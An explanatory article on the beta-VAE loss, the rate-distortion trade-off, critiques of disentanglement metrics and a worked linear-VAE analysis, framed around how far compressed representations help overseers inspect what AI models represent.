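# The Beta-VAE Trade-off Between Reconstruction and Compression, and What It Says About Inspecting AI Representations

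## The two terms of the loss, and what it means to inspect a representation

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that turns each input, such as a picture, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the amount of information in the list. A beta-VAE is a VAE with an adjustable weight, beta, on that penalty. On simple images, raising beta sometimes produces lists in which individual numbers correspond to things people can name, such as the position or size of a shape.

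This matters to AI safety because overseers, the people or trusted systems that have to judge what a model represents or is doing, can learn very little from the raw numbers inside a large model. If compression tends to push a network towards numbers that correspond to concepts people can name, then tuning compression could make models easier to inspect. But today's large language models were not trained as VAEs, so their internal numbers have no such compression penalty. Methods that add one afterwards usually fit a second network to those numbers.

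### From autoencoder to loss function

An autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an input x to a code z, and a decoder, which maps z back to an approximation of x. The numbers in z are called latents. A plain autoencoder maps each input to a single point z. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, whose encoder instead outputs a probability distribution over codes, with a mean and a standard deviation for each latent. To rebuild an input, the program draws a code at random from that distribution and passes it to the decoder, which assigns a probability to every possible x. The program draws the code by multiplying standard normal noise by the standard deviation and adding the mean. These operations are differentiable, so gradients can pass through the sampling step to train the encoder.

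A VAE also needs a prior, a fixed distribution over codes that stays the same whatever the input. The usual choice gives every latent an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaged over the data, the loss is then

loss = distortion + beta × rate

Distortion is the error in rebuilding the input from the code, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the true input. Rate is the average KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior. A KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the average extra message length needed to send samples from the first using a coding scheme designed for the second instead of the first. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

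Setting beta to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. The negative of its loss is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log probability the model assigns to the data. Kingma and Welling noted that their derivation fixes the weight on the second term, so the user doesn't have to choose one, as other autoencoders require. In a beta-VAE, the user chooses this weight by setting beta.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without the rate term, the encoder could map each input to a narrow distribution far from all the others. Reconstruction would be excellent, but the space of codes would be "fractured". The rate term pulls all these distributions towards the same prior, so they start to overlap, and the encoder can keep inputs apart only where doing so reduces distortion enough to outweigh the added penalty. This pressure to be selective is the reason to hope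 that compression organises a code.

### What one latent costs

For a single latent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, against a standard normal prior, the KL divergence has an exact formula, which Kingma and Welling derive in an appendix:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) nats

Suppose that, for one image, the encoder gives a latent a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL penalty is ½ (4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 3.81 nats (5.5 bits). A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 matches the prior, so its penalty is ½ (0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0. A latent that matches the prior for every input carries no information about the input, which is called posterior collapse.

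The formula has two parts. The first is half the square of the mean, which contributes 2 of the 3.81 nats when the mean is 2 and would contribute 8 if the mean were 4. The other 1.81 nats come from the latent's precision. This part grows slowly, since making an already narrow latent ten times narrower adds only about 2.3 nats. With beta at 4, the same latent adds about 15.2 to the loss for that picture, so the total loss is lower if the latent falls back to the prior, unless using the latent reduces distortion by at least that much.

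A latent's contribution to the rate can exceed the information it carries, though. If an encoder gives a latent a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for every picture, the latent adds 3.81 nats to the rate each time but carries no information about which picture went in. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier result to split the rate into two parts. One is the mutual information between input and code, which is how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the input. The other is the mismatch between the prior and the overall distribution of codes across the dataset. In the example, all 3.81 nats are mismatch.

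A value of beta also means little by itself. Many VAEs give the decoder a normal distribution with a fixed variance, so distortion is the squared error divided by twice that variance, plus a constant. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, show that beta and the variance then act as a single setting, their product. A beta of 4 with a variance of one half trains the same model as a beta of 1 with a variance of 2, apart from a rescaled learning rate. Two papers that both report a beta of 4 may therefore make quite different trade-offs, and a reader can compare them only if both state the variance.

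### How much the code carries

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, gave the standard account of the trade-off between the two terms. Write H for the entropy of the data (the average information in one input, which the dataset fixes), D for distortion, R for rate and I for the mutual information between input and code. Then

H − D ≤ I ≤ R

Both bounds hold because a KL divergence is never negative. The mutual information measures how much the encoder's distribution for each input differs from the average of those distributions over the dataset. The rate uses the prior instead of that average, and replacing the average with any other distribution can only raise the result. H − D equals the mutual information when the decoder is the best possible one for that encoder. A worse decoder has a higher distortion, so H − D falls below the mutual information.

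Together, the two bounds imply that D + R can never fall below H. With networks of unlimited capacity, every combination of D and R that adds up to H is achievable. At one extreme, the rate equals H and the distortion is zero, so the code holds everything and the decoder rebuilds each input perfectly. At the other, the rate is zero and the distortion equals H, because the decoder ignores the code and has learned only what the dataset looks like in general. The ordinary VAE loss is the same at both extremes and everywhere between them, so a good score doesn't show how much information the code carries about the input.

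Beta sets the trade-off between distortion and rate. At the minimum of the loss D + beta × R, distortion falls by beta nats per extra nat of rate, so beta is the steepness of the curve of best achievable pairs at the point where training settles. Increasing beta favours codes that hold less information. But if a stretch of the curve is straight and its steepness equals beta, all points on it have the same loss, and the choice of beta doesn't determine which one training reaches.

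Alemi and colleagues built a small example of such a tie. A hidden coin that lands on one side 70% of the time picks one of two overlapping bell curves, and the observed value is a noisy reading from that curve, sorted into one of 30 bins. They set the noise so that an observation carries 0.5 nats of information about the coin. A very flexible model trained on the ordinary loss reproduced the distribution of the data, but it had a rate of 0.0002 nats and its code mixed the two sides of the coin completely. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion subject to a target rate of 0.5 nats. It matched the data equally well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its code fell into two clusters holding about 70% and 30% of the cases. This method requires choosing the right target, which they could do here because they knew how the data were generated.

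The same thing happens with real images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained twelve architectures at values of beta from 0.1 to 10. The figures below come from one that pairs a simple encoder with a powerful decoder that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

| Beta | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Sum (nats) | What the reconstructions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |
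| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and its stroke width; details varied |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing; one 8 came back as a 3 |

The models in the last two rows differ by only 0.3 nats in the sum of rate and distortion and by 0.1 in beta, yet only one has a usable code. The model at beta 1.00 is the attractive one for reading a code. Naming one of ten equally common digits takes 2.3 nats, so a rate of 6.2 nats leaves some room for how the strokes look and hardly any for individual pixels. Alemi and colleagues call this model a "semantic encoder", and they advise researchers to report rate and distortion separately because the sum doesn't show this difference.

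An overseer needs to be able to read a code, but rate and distortion only bound how much information it contains. Scrambling the code by any reversible rule leaves the mutual information unchanged, though it may make the code hard to read for a person who could follow the original.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position. No prior applies to it and no decoder has to rebuild the text from it, so it has neither a rate nor a distortion in the sense above. A common working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the strong version in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, where an activation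 is approximately a sum of fixed feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. They regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features with curved or otherwise non-linear forms.

Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, though this does little harm if few are active at a time. A single neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, which makes it polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to just one concept. In a beta-VAE, a tighter limit on nats sometimes makes single latents easier to name, whereas under superposition a shortage of dimensions makes single neurons harder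 to name. The effect of compression on legibility therefore depends on whether information or dimensions are scarce.

Researchers disagree about how well superposition describes real language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea in very small networks, presents superposition as likely to exist in real models but its detailed geometry as much less certain. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence. He attributed the polysemantic neurons in a much-studied image model largely to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools, and reported that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.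 In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to a language model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A large model would be slow to read even if its neurons were legible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons an overseer would have to read rose about twentyfold.

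### Three tests of inspectability

A representation is inspectable if an overseer can use it to correctly answer questions about what the model represents. A claim of inspectability is only as reliable as the test behind it, and researchers have called representations inspectable based on tests of very different strength.

In a matching test, researchers check whether latents line up with factors they already know. This works best when they made the data themselves. If a program drew the shapes in a dataset, for example, they know the exact position, size and rotation in every picture. They can then calculate a score for how closely each latent follows one of these factors, without anyone having to interpret the latents. A code in which each latent tracks a single factor is called disentangled.

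In a prediction test, a person or another model receives the latents, or descriptions of them, and has to predict something, such as which inputs will make a neuron fire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) evaluated their descriptions of neurons this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Many things are easy to guess, so the result should be compared with that of a user who never saw the latents. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that had only the transcript. They cite another showing that standard benchmarks for describing activations in words can be solved without access to the model's internals.

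The hardest of the three is a verification test, in which a reader has to tell a true account of the model from a false one. It comes closest to the overseer's job, since an overseer does not know the answer beforehand and may well receive a wrong one. It is also awkward to set up, because someone must produce accounts that are plausible but known to be false.

Success at matching does not ensure success at verification, partly because the researcher picks the factors. A high score therefore shows that the code contains what the researcher thought to look for. It does not cover things nobody has listed, which are an overseer's main worry with a large model, or concepts with no natural human description, which Barez and colleagues say a network may have.

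A more serious problem is that a representation can contain information the model doesn't use. Suppose a latent in a model that screens loan applications tracks the applicant's age perfectly, and so gets a perfect score for matching. The model might reject older applicants because of their age, or it might work out their age, ignore it and decide on income. The latent looks the same in both cases, so someone has to change it and see whether the decision changes. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to the model's behaviour. The problem is milder in a VAE with a simple decoder, where the code is the only route from the input to its reconstruction. In a language model, information can bypass any one activation through other positions in the text.

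A convincing explanation is only weak evidence that the explanation is true. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to predict human emotions, because their analysis did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in AI, where several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned is false. The paper recommends that researchers test each finding against explicit rival hypotheses about what the network computes. A matching score does not provide this test. It compares the latents with the factors the researcher supplied, so it would be the same even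 if the researcher were wrong about what the network does with those factors.

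## The beta-VAE on images of simple shapes

The claim that a higher beta makes a code easier to read comes from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested it on computer-generated images in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016). They took the idea from a theory of vision in which the brain removes redundancy from visual input and separates signals that vary independently. The KL penalty applies similar pressures because it limits information and its prior treats the latents as independent.

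### The first experiments

The dataset has 737,280 black-and-white pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Each shows a heart, an oval or a square in one of six sizes, at one of 40 angles, and at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) later released the dataset as *dSprites*, and researchers still use it to test disentanglement.

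Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE with ten latents on these pictures. At a beta of 4, five latents collapsed to the prior and the other five carried information. One followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size. The other two followed rotation and behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle, which makes sense because an angle, unlike a position on a straight scale, returns to its starting point after a full turn. None of the five was devoted to shape. With beta at 0, which removes the penalty, the code was dense and showed no such pattern.

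The separated code also worked better on pictures unlike those in training. The team removed some combinations from the data, such as all small squares, which left about 55% of the pictures. The model with a beta of 4 still separated the factors on the missing combinations, while the model with a beta of 0 did much worse. The team then gave the encoder pictures of mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, and used a linear map to pass its codes to a decoder that could draw these new shapes. The reconstructions had roughly the right position, size and angle, with some confusion between shapes. The average pixel error was 0.42 for the separated code and 0.93 for the code learned without a penalty.

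Disentanglement fell when the researchers thinned out the data so that neighbouring positions, sizes and angles were further apart, and retuning the model did not restore it. The method seems to need data that change in small steps. In another experiment, the pictures showed an amoeba with four arms whose lengths varied in linked pairs. The model used one latent for each pair, and a third to switch between two halves of one pair's range. Someone who expected one latent per arm would have misread these latents, because they matched what varied independently in the data rather than the parts a person sees.

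### Latent traversals

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) named the model in *β-VAE* and extended it to pictures for which nobody had a full list of factors. They interpreted the code using latent traversals. A traversal encodes one picture, moves one latent in steps from −3 to 3 (three standard deviations either side of the prior's mean) while holding the others fixed, and decodes each step. The latent controls whatever changes along the resulting row of pictures.

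Higgins and colleagues ran traversals on computer-generated faces, computer models of chairs, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table gives the beta used for the published traversals and a normalised value, which is beta times the number of latents divided by the number of input values (pixels, or pixels times three for colour). They proposed this normalisation for comparing models of different sizes, and the normalised values in the table are calculated from the sizes they list.

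| Data | Beta | Normalised beta | Factors seen in traversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 4 | 0.01 | Position, size, rotation |
| Chairs | 5 | 0.04 | Viewing angle, width, leg style |
| Faces | 20 | 0.16 | Viewing angle, height of view, lighting |
| CelebA | 250 | 0.65 | Viewing angle, emotion, hair style, skin colour, others |

Even after normalisation, the values differ by a factor of about 65, so a user has to find a new beta for each dataset. Part of this difference may come from the decoder, since the CelebA model assumed normally distributed pixels and the others did not.

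The ordinary VAE did worse on most of these datasets. On CelebA, the latent that turned the head also changed the person's emotion, gender and glasses. On chairs, the VAE mixed width with leg style. The beta-VAE separated these factors, and could produce an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that did not exist in the dataset. But viewers have to interpret much of what a traversal shows. One CelebA latent ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, and the paper lists this as a single discovered factor, age/gender, though most people would count age and gender separately.

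Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, thought traversals were useful for spotting failures but unsuitable for comparing methods. For a fair comparison, a person would have to look at traversals from many starting images, training runs and stages of training, and their judgment would still be subjective. But for data without known factors, Kim and Mnih saw no alternative at the time. Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing beta by looking at the traversals when labels are missing, and on the simple shapes this gave nearly the same beta as their numerical score. A user who follows this advice picks a model because its traversals look clean, so those traversals are no longer independent evidence that the method works.

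### The disentanglement score

For the simple shapes, the numerical score works as follows:

1. Pick one of four factors at random (horizontal position, vertical position, size or rotation). Suppose it is size.
2. Generate two pictures with the same size and random values for everything else.
3. Encode both, and record how far apart the two pictures are on each latent, ignoring the sign.
4. Repeat with many pairs that share a size, and average. This gives one list of ten numbers.
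5. Build many such lists, with different factors held fixed, and train a linear classifier to say which factor it was. Its accuracy on new lists is the score.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a version that averages 64 pairs for each list and uses 10,000 lists for training and 5,000 for testing. Guessing would score 25%. If a single latent tracks size and nothing else, its average difference is zero whenever size is fixed, so the classifier only has to find which average is zero.

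Higgins and colleagues compared the beta-VAE with several other methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. InfoGAN trains one network to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and makes some of the first network's input numbers recoverable from the image. DC-IGN is an autoencoder trained with some labels, unlike the other methods.

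| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE (beta 4) | 99.23% |
| PCA | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| ICA | 42.03% |

Two details in the appendix qualify this seemingly near-perfect result. The score leaves out shape, the factor for which the model had no latent. And the researchers trained each model ten times, scored each copy three times, and threw away the worst 15 of the 30 scores to exclude runs in which training had failed.

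Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, repeated the test and kept every run. The beta-VAE averaged 89%, with a median of 95%. PCA also averaged 89%, ICA 84% after careful tuning, and the ordinary VAE 82%. The beta-VAE's lead over the ordinary VAE shrank from 38 points to 7 in the mean, or 14 in the median. When they included shape, the averages were 75% for the beta-VAE, 70% for PCA and 64% for the ordinary VAE. A convolutional network, which suits images better, brought the beta-VAE's median close to 100% on four factors and to about 90% on five. The exact figures are uncertain because they had only four training runs per setting, but a beta of 4 beat a beta of 1 on these pictures.

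PCA's high score is surprising because its components do not generally correspond to single factors. PCA probably scores well because the classifier can weigh all ten numbers together, so it doesn't need a single latent to represent each factor. Fil and colleagues found that averaging over more pairs raised the scores of PCA and ICA considerably and made different values of beta harder to tell apart.

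Kim and Mnih found a worse flaw. They trained a beta-VAE that scored 100% without encoding rotation. It used three latents, one for each of the two position coordinates and one for size. Whenever one of those factors was fixed, the matching latent showed no difference. When rotation was fixed, all three latents showed differences, and the classifier learned to predict "rotation" from that pattern. In general, a model can get a perfect score with one factor missing. Their replacement metric uses only which latent varies least while a factor is fixed, so a factor without a latent lowers the score. On this stricter test, the beta-VAE with a beta of 4 averaged about 0.73 out of 1.

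Even without this flaw, the score measures whether a classifier can tell which property stayed the same, while an observer would usually want to know the property's value. In an appendix, Higgins and colleagues tested this too by training a linear classifier to read each factor's value from the code. With the beta-VAE, it got the horizontal position right 52% of the time (guessing would give about 3%), size 43% (17%), rotation 20% (2.5%) and shape 50% (33%). The test is harsh, because an answer one step off counts as wrong. Still, the average over all five factors was 43% for the beta-VAE and 41% for PCA, a far smaller gap than in the main table. PCA was better at position, and the beta-VAE was better at size, rotation and shape, though ICA beat it on shape.

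### Too little beta and too much

For a given number of latents, the disentanglement score rises with beta to a peak and then falls. Higgins and colleagues found this with codes of different sizes, up to about 200 latents, and larger codes needed a higher normalised beta to reach the peak. They attribute both the rise and the fall to capacity. With a low beta, the code has more capacity than it needs, so it can spread a factor over several latents. With a very high beta, it has too little capacity for all the factors, so the model puts several of them into the same latents. Disentangled codes often gave blurrier reconstructions than entangled ones, so choosing models by image quality will tend to favour codes that are hard to interpret.

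Kim and Mnih relate the curve to the two parts of the rate. Penalising the mismatch with the prior helps by pushing the latents towards independence, but penalising the information about the picture eventually removes the factors from the latents. Beta multiplies both penalties, so the user cannot strengthen one effect without strengthening the other.

*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) examines two newer scores that also peak at middling values of beta. Each score measures how much more informative the best latent for a factor is than the second best. If no latent carries any information, the score is zero. A low score at high beta may therefore come from an empty code rather than a tangled one. These problems have different remedies, so it's worth checking the rate before drawing conclusions from the score.

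The peak isn't always above 1 either. Fil and colleagues also used a harder dataset of rendered robotics scenes with seven factors, where a beta of 0.1 did best among the settings they tested, followed by 1. Their models reconstructed these scenes poorly, and they suspect that a model has to reconstruct images reasonably well before a stronger penalty can help it separate the factors.

### Which factors a small budget covers first

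Higgins and colleagues had shown that a higher beta could help the latents match factors people recognise, but they hadn't explained much about why. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offered an explanation based on how a model uses a limited number of nats.

Each latent acts as a noisy channel. When the rate is low, the distributions for different pictures overlap, and the decoder sometimes mistakes one picture for another. These mistakes add little reconstruction error when the two pictures are nearly the same, so the arrangement with the lowest loss gives similar pictures neighbouring codes. As a result, the decoded picture changes smoothly during a traversal.

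In a small experiment, the images showed a fuzzy blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents, and in places a small step along a latent made the blob jump or appear twice. With a beta of 150, the model used two latents, and a small step always moved the blob slightly.

The budget argument also predicts the order in which the model encodes the factors. When few nats are available, the model should use them where they reduce reconstruction error most. In the shapes dataset, this means encoding position first, because drawing a shape a few pixels off makes many pixels wrong. Each additional nat about position reduces the error less, until a nat about size would reduce it more. Burgess and colleagues add that the encoder's noise is independent for each latent, which favours using separate latents for factors that need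 different precision. This part of the argument can be made exact for a linear VAE.

They tested the order with a simplified model that received the true factors directly, each through its own noisy channel, and generated the image from them. They raised the total information budget from 0.5 to 25 nats during training.

| Total KL (nats) | What the reconstructions showed |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Position only, with a blurry shape |
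| 7.3 | Position and size |
| 15.4 | Position, size and which shape it was |
| 23.8 | All of these and rotation |

When the total KL was below 5 nats, the two position factors split it equally, at about 1.5 nats each in the first row of the table, and the other factors used none. The KL for size began to rise at a total of around 6 nats. Specifying both positions exactly takes 6.9 nats (twice the logarithm of 32), so the model began encoding size before it had encoded position exactly, as the argument predicts. The model was given the factors already separated, so the experiment supports the claim about order but can't show that a VAE would separate them from pixels alone.

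The rate can also be much higher than the information in a code. Identifying one of 737,280 equally common pictures takes only 13.5 nats, so when the total rate was 23.8 nats, at least 10 of them came from mismatch with the prior rather than from information about the picture.

### Raising the budget during training

If factors enter one at a time as the budget grows, a trainer can start with a tiny budget and increase it slowly, so that each factor settles into a latent before the next arrives. Burgess and colleagues replaced the beta-VAE loss with

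loss = distortion + γ × |rate − C|

where C is the target rate in nats and γ (gamma) is a fixed weight. They set γ to 1,000, high enough to keep the actual rate close to the target throughout. For the simple shapes, C rose in a straight line from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. For CelebA it rose to 50. Under the old loss every nat cost the same from start to finish. Here a rate below the target costs as much as one above it, so the model has to use its budget and cannot let the whole code collapse.

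On a coloured version of the shapes, a model with ten latents separated the factors and reconstructed the images almost perfectly, judging by eye. From highest KL to lowest, the latents tracked vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, followed by three latents for colour. No latent had tracked shape in the earlier experiments. The remaining two latents had almost zero KL, and changing them did not change the image. The evidence again consists of traversals, so it supports the improvement in sharpness better than the claim that the method is robust.

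The user still has to choose the final target, and Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020) argue in *ControlVAE* that a fixed, very large γ makes training concentrate on hitting the KL target at the expense of reconstruction. Their alternative measures the KL at every training step, lowers beta if the KL is under the target and raises beta if it is over. They report lower reconstruction error than the fixed-γ method and more disentangled factors. With both methods the user sets an amount of information, which is easier to compare between models than a value of beta.

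### What an observer gained

Someone inspecting the shapes model could ignore half of its latents, because their KL was near zero, which meant they were unused. Changing each remaining latent and looking at the resulting images showed what it did, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between a latent and a factor. Most of these latents were easy to name from a single row of images.

The scores in these experiments come from matching tests performed by a classifier. None of the experiments measured how well people could use the names, and none included a prediction or verification test with people.

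The conditions were also very favourable. The shapes have five factors, which are independent because every combination appears exactly once. The researchers knew all five in advance, so they could calculate a score and use it to choose beta. The decoder produced pictures, which people can read without training. With images of chairs, only this last condition clearly held. Burgess and colleagues could still recognise changes in size, viewing angle and the style of the legs and back, but they wrote that it was unclear what the separate latents should correspond to.

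An observer also could not choose which factors the code kept. Pixel error determined that, giving position the highest priority and rotation the lowest. Higgins and colleagues note that raising beta can lose factors that alter only a few pixels. A higher beta could therefore make the remaining latents easier to name while removing a small detail the observer needs to know, such as whether a person in a photograph is holding a weapon.

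## A linear VAE worked by hand: what a higher beta deletes

A beta-VAE drops a detail when encoding it would raise the penalty more than it would lower the distortion. In a linear VAE, where the encoder and decoder can only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results, we can use simple algebra to calculate exactly when this happens.

### The cost and value of a nat

Suppose the data vary along several perpendicular directions, with a normal distribution along each, and the code has one latent per direction. Call the variance along one direction v. The decoder's noise is normal with variance s, so distortion is the squared error divided by 2s, plus a constant.

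With no information about a direction, the decoder's best guess is the average, and the squared error is v. With a rate of R nats, the lowest possible error is v × e^(−2R), so each extra nat divides the error by about 7.4. When the remaining error is E, a small increase in the rate lowers distortion by E/s per nat and adds beta per nat to the penalty. Increasing the rate lowers the loss until E has fallen to beta × s. If v is below beta × s to begin with, any use of the latent raises the loss, so the latent stays at the prior. The solution for each direction is

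squared error = v or beta × s, whichever is smaller

rate = ½ ln(v / (beta × s)), or 0 if v is below beta × s

Wang and Ziyin (2022) proved in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* that this is the global minimum and derived the weights that reach it. The table applies the formulas to three factors with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, using s = 0.1.

| Beta | Rate, variance 4 | Rate, variance 1 | Rate, variance 0.25 | Total rate (nats) | Total squared error |
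|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 3.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |

Raising beta from 1 to 4 removes 0.69 nats from each factor that has at least that much. The smallest factor has only 0.46 nats, so it drops to zero. Each factor reaches zero when beta equals its variance divided by s, which is 2.5 for the smallest factor and 10 and 40 for the other two.

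A higher beta also shrinks the surviving factors. On average, the decoder returns a factor at a fraction 1 − (beta × s)/v of its true value, so at a beta of 4 the largest factor comes back at 90% and the middle one at 60%. Wang and Ziyin contrast this with giving the model fewer latents, which removes the smallest factors and leaves the others alone. In this example, a model with two latents and a beta of 1 would lose the same factor as the model with a beta of 4, but its total error would be 0.45 instead of 1.05.

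The formula also roughly predicts how nonlinear models behave. Wang and Ziyin trained VAEs with two-layer networks and five latents on handwritten digits, with s at 1. From the variances of the data, the linear theory predicts that latents drop out at betas of 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. The trained models collapsed completely at a beta of around 5, and their generated digits became blurrier and more alike as beta rose toward that value. Wang and Ziyin's proof covers only where the minimum lies, and training might not find it. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) studied training in a linear model and found a sharp threshold for beta above which the collapsed state is the only stable one.

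### What disappears first

The order in which factors are lost depends only on their variance. As with the images of shapes, a factor's importance to an overseer has no effect. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in terms of the decoder, where a large s leads the model to treat small variations as noise.

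Variance depends on units. Doubling the numbers that record the third factor would raise its variance from 0.25 to 1, so the factor would survive a beta of 4. An overseer could protect a factor this way, but only if they already knew about it.

Variance also depends on how often something happens. An event that shifts the input by 5 units in 1% of cases contributes a variance of only about 0.25, so a linear VAE with a beta of 4 drops it but keeps the first factor, which typically varies by only 2 units. A nonlinear encoder could do better in principle, because flagging such a rare event takes only about 0.06 nats on average.

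Nonlinear models can lose rare cases too. D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2024), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, trained beta-VAEs on small images with one vertical bar in the upper half and another in the lower half. In one dataset, the lower bar was on the left ten times as often as on the right. With a budget of 0.3 nats, the model encoded the lower bar's position only when it was on the left. Given an image with the lower bar on the right, the model drew it on the left.

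This kind of error is worse for an overseer than blur, which at least gives some warning that information is missing. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports a similar case, in which some models with a beta of 4 failed to encode the rotation of a cube. They reconstructed the cube as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, so someone who saw only the reconstruction would have no reason to doubt it.

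D'Amato and colleagues also added classification tasks to the loss. The code then preserved details that mattered for those tasks even at low rates, and reconstruction got worse. This gives the overseer some control over what the code keeps, though again only for questions chosen before training.

### Why latents line up with factors

The calculation assumed that each latent handles one direction, but the loss as written so far gives no reason for this. Rotating a code with two latents by 45 degrees makes each latent a mixture of two factors. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, the reconstructions stay the same. The rate also stays the same, because the usual prior is spread equally in all directions. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proved that the loss is identical for every rotation, provided the encoder can output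 any normal distribution.

In practice, VAE encoders have less freedom. They output one standard deviation per latent, which makes the noise in each latent independent of the noise in the others. This is called a diagonal posterior. Researchers adopted it mainly to simplify the computation, hence "by accident" in the title.

The factors with variances of 4 and 1 show how this restriction favours one rotation. At a beta of 1, the best code has a noise variance of 0.025 in the first latent and 0.1 in the second, because errors in the first increase the reconstruction error more. After a 45-degree rotation, the ideal noise would be a tilted ellipse, narrow along one diagonal and wide along the other. Independent noise in each latent cannot form that shape, so the best option is a variance of 0.04 in both, which raises the loss by 0.22 nats per input. If both factors had a variance of 4, the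 ideal noise would form a circle, which is the same at every angle, so rotating the code would not change the loss.

Lucas and colleagues proved for the general linear case that, if all the variances differ, the best linear VAE recovers the same directions as PCA, one per latent. Without the diagonal restriction, the solution fixes only the space these directions span, and any rotation within it does equally well.

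Rolínek and colleagues extended the argument to nonlinear decoders. They proved that the error caused by the encoder's noise is lowest when small changes to different latents move the output in directions at right angles to each other. The proof uses a slightly modified loss and assumes that every latent is either precise or unused. In their experiments, an approximation of the rate based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the true value for at least 90% of training.

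They also tested the cause directly by training a beta-VAE without the diagonal restriction. The table shows the results on the simple shapes. The disentanglement score measures how much better the best latent predicts a factor than the second-best latent does. A lower distance means the latents' effects are closer to right angles.

| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from right angles |
|---|---|---|
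| Beta-VAE, diagonal | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE, diagonal | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE, unrestricted | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Removing the restriction took away most of the beta-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder, even though the penalty on information remained. This is good evidence that the advantage depends on the shape of the noise as well as on compression. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) reached the same conclusion by a separate derivation and pointed out that other restrictions on the noise would encourage other structures in the decoder.

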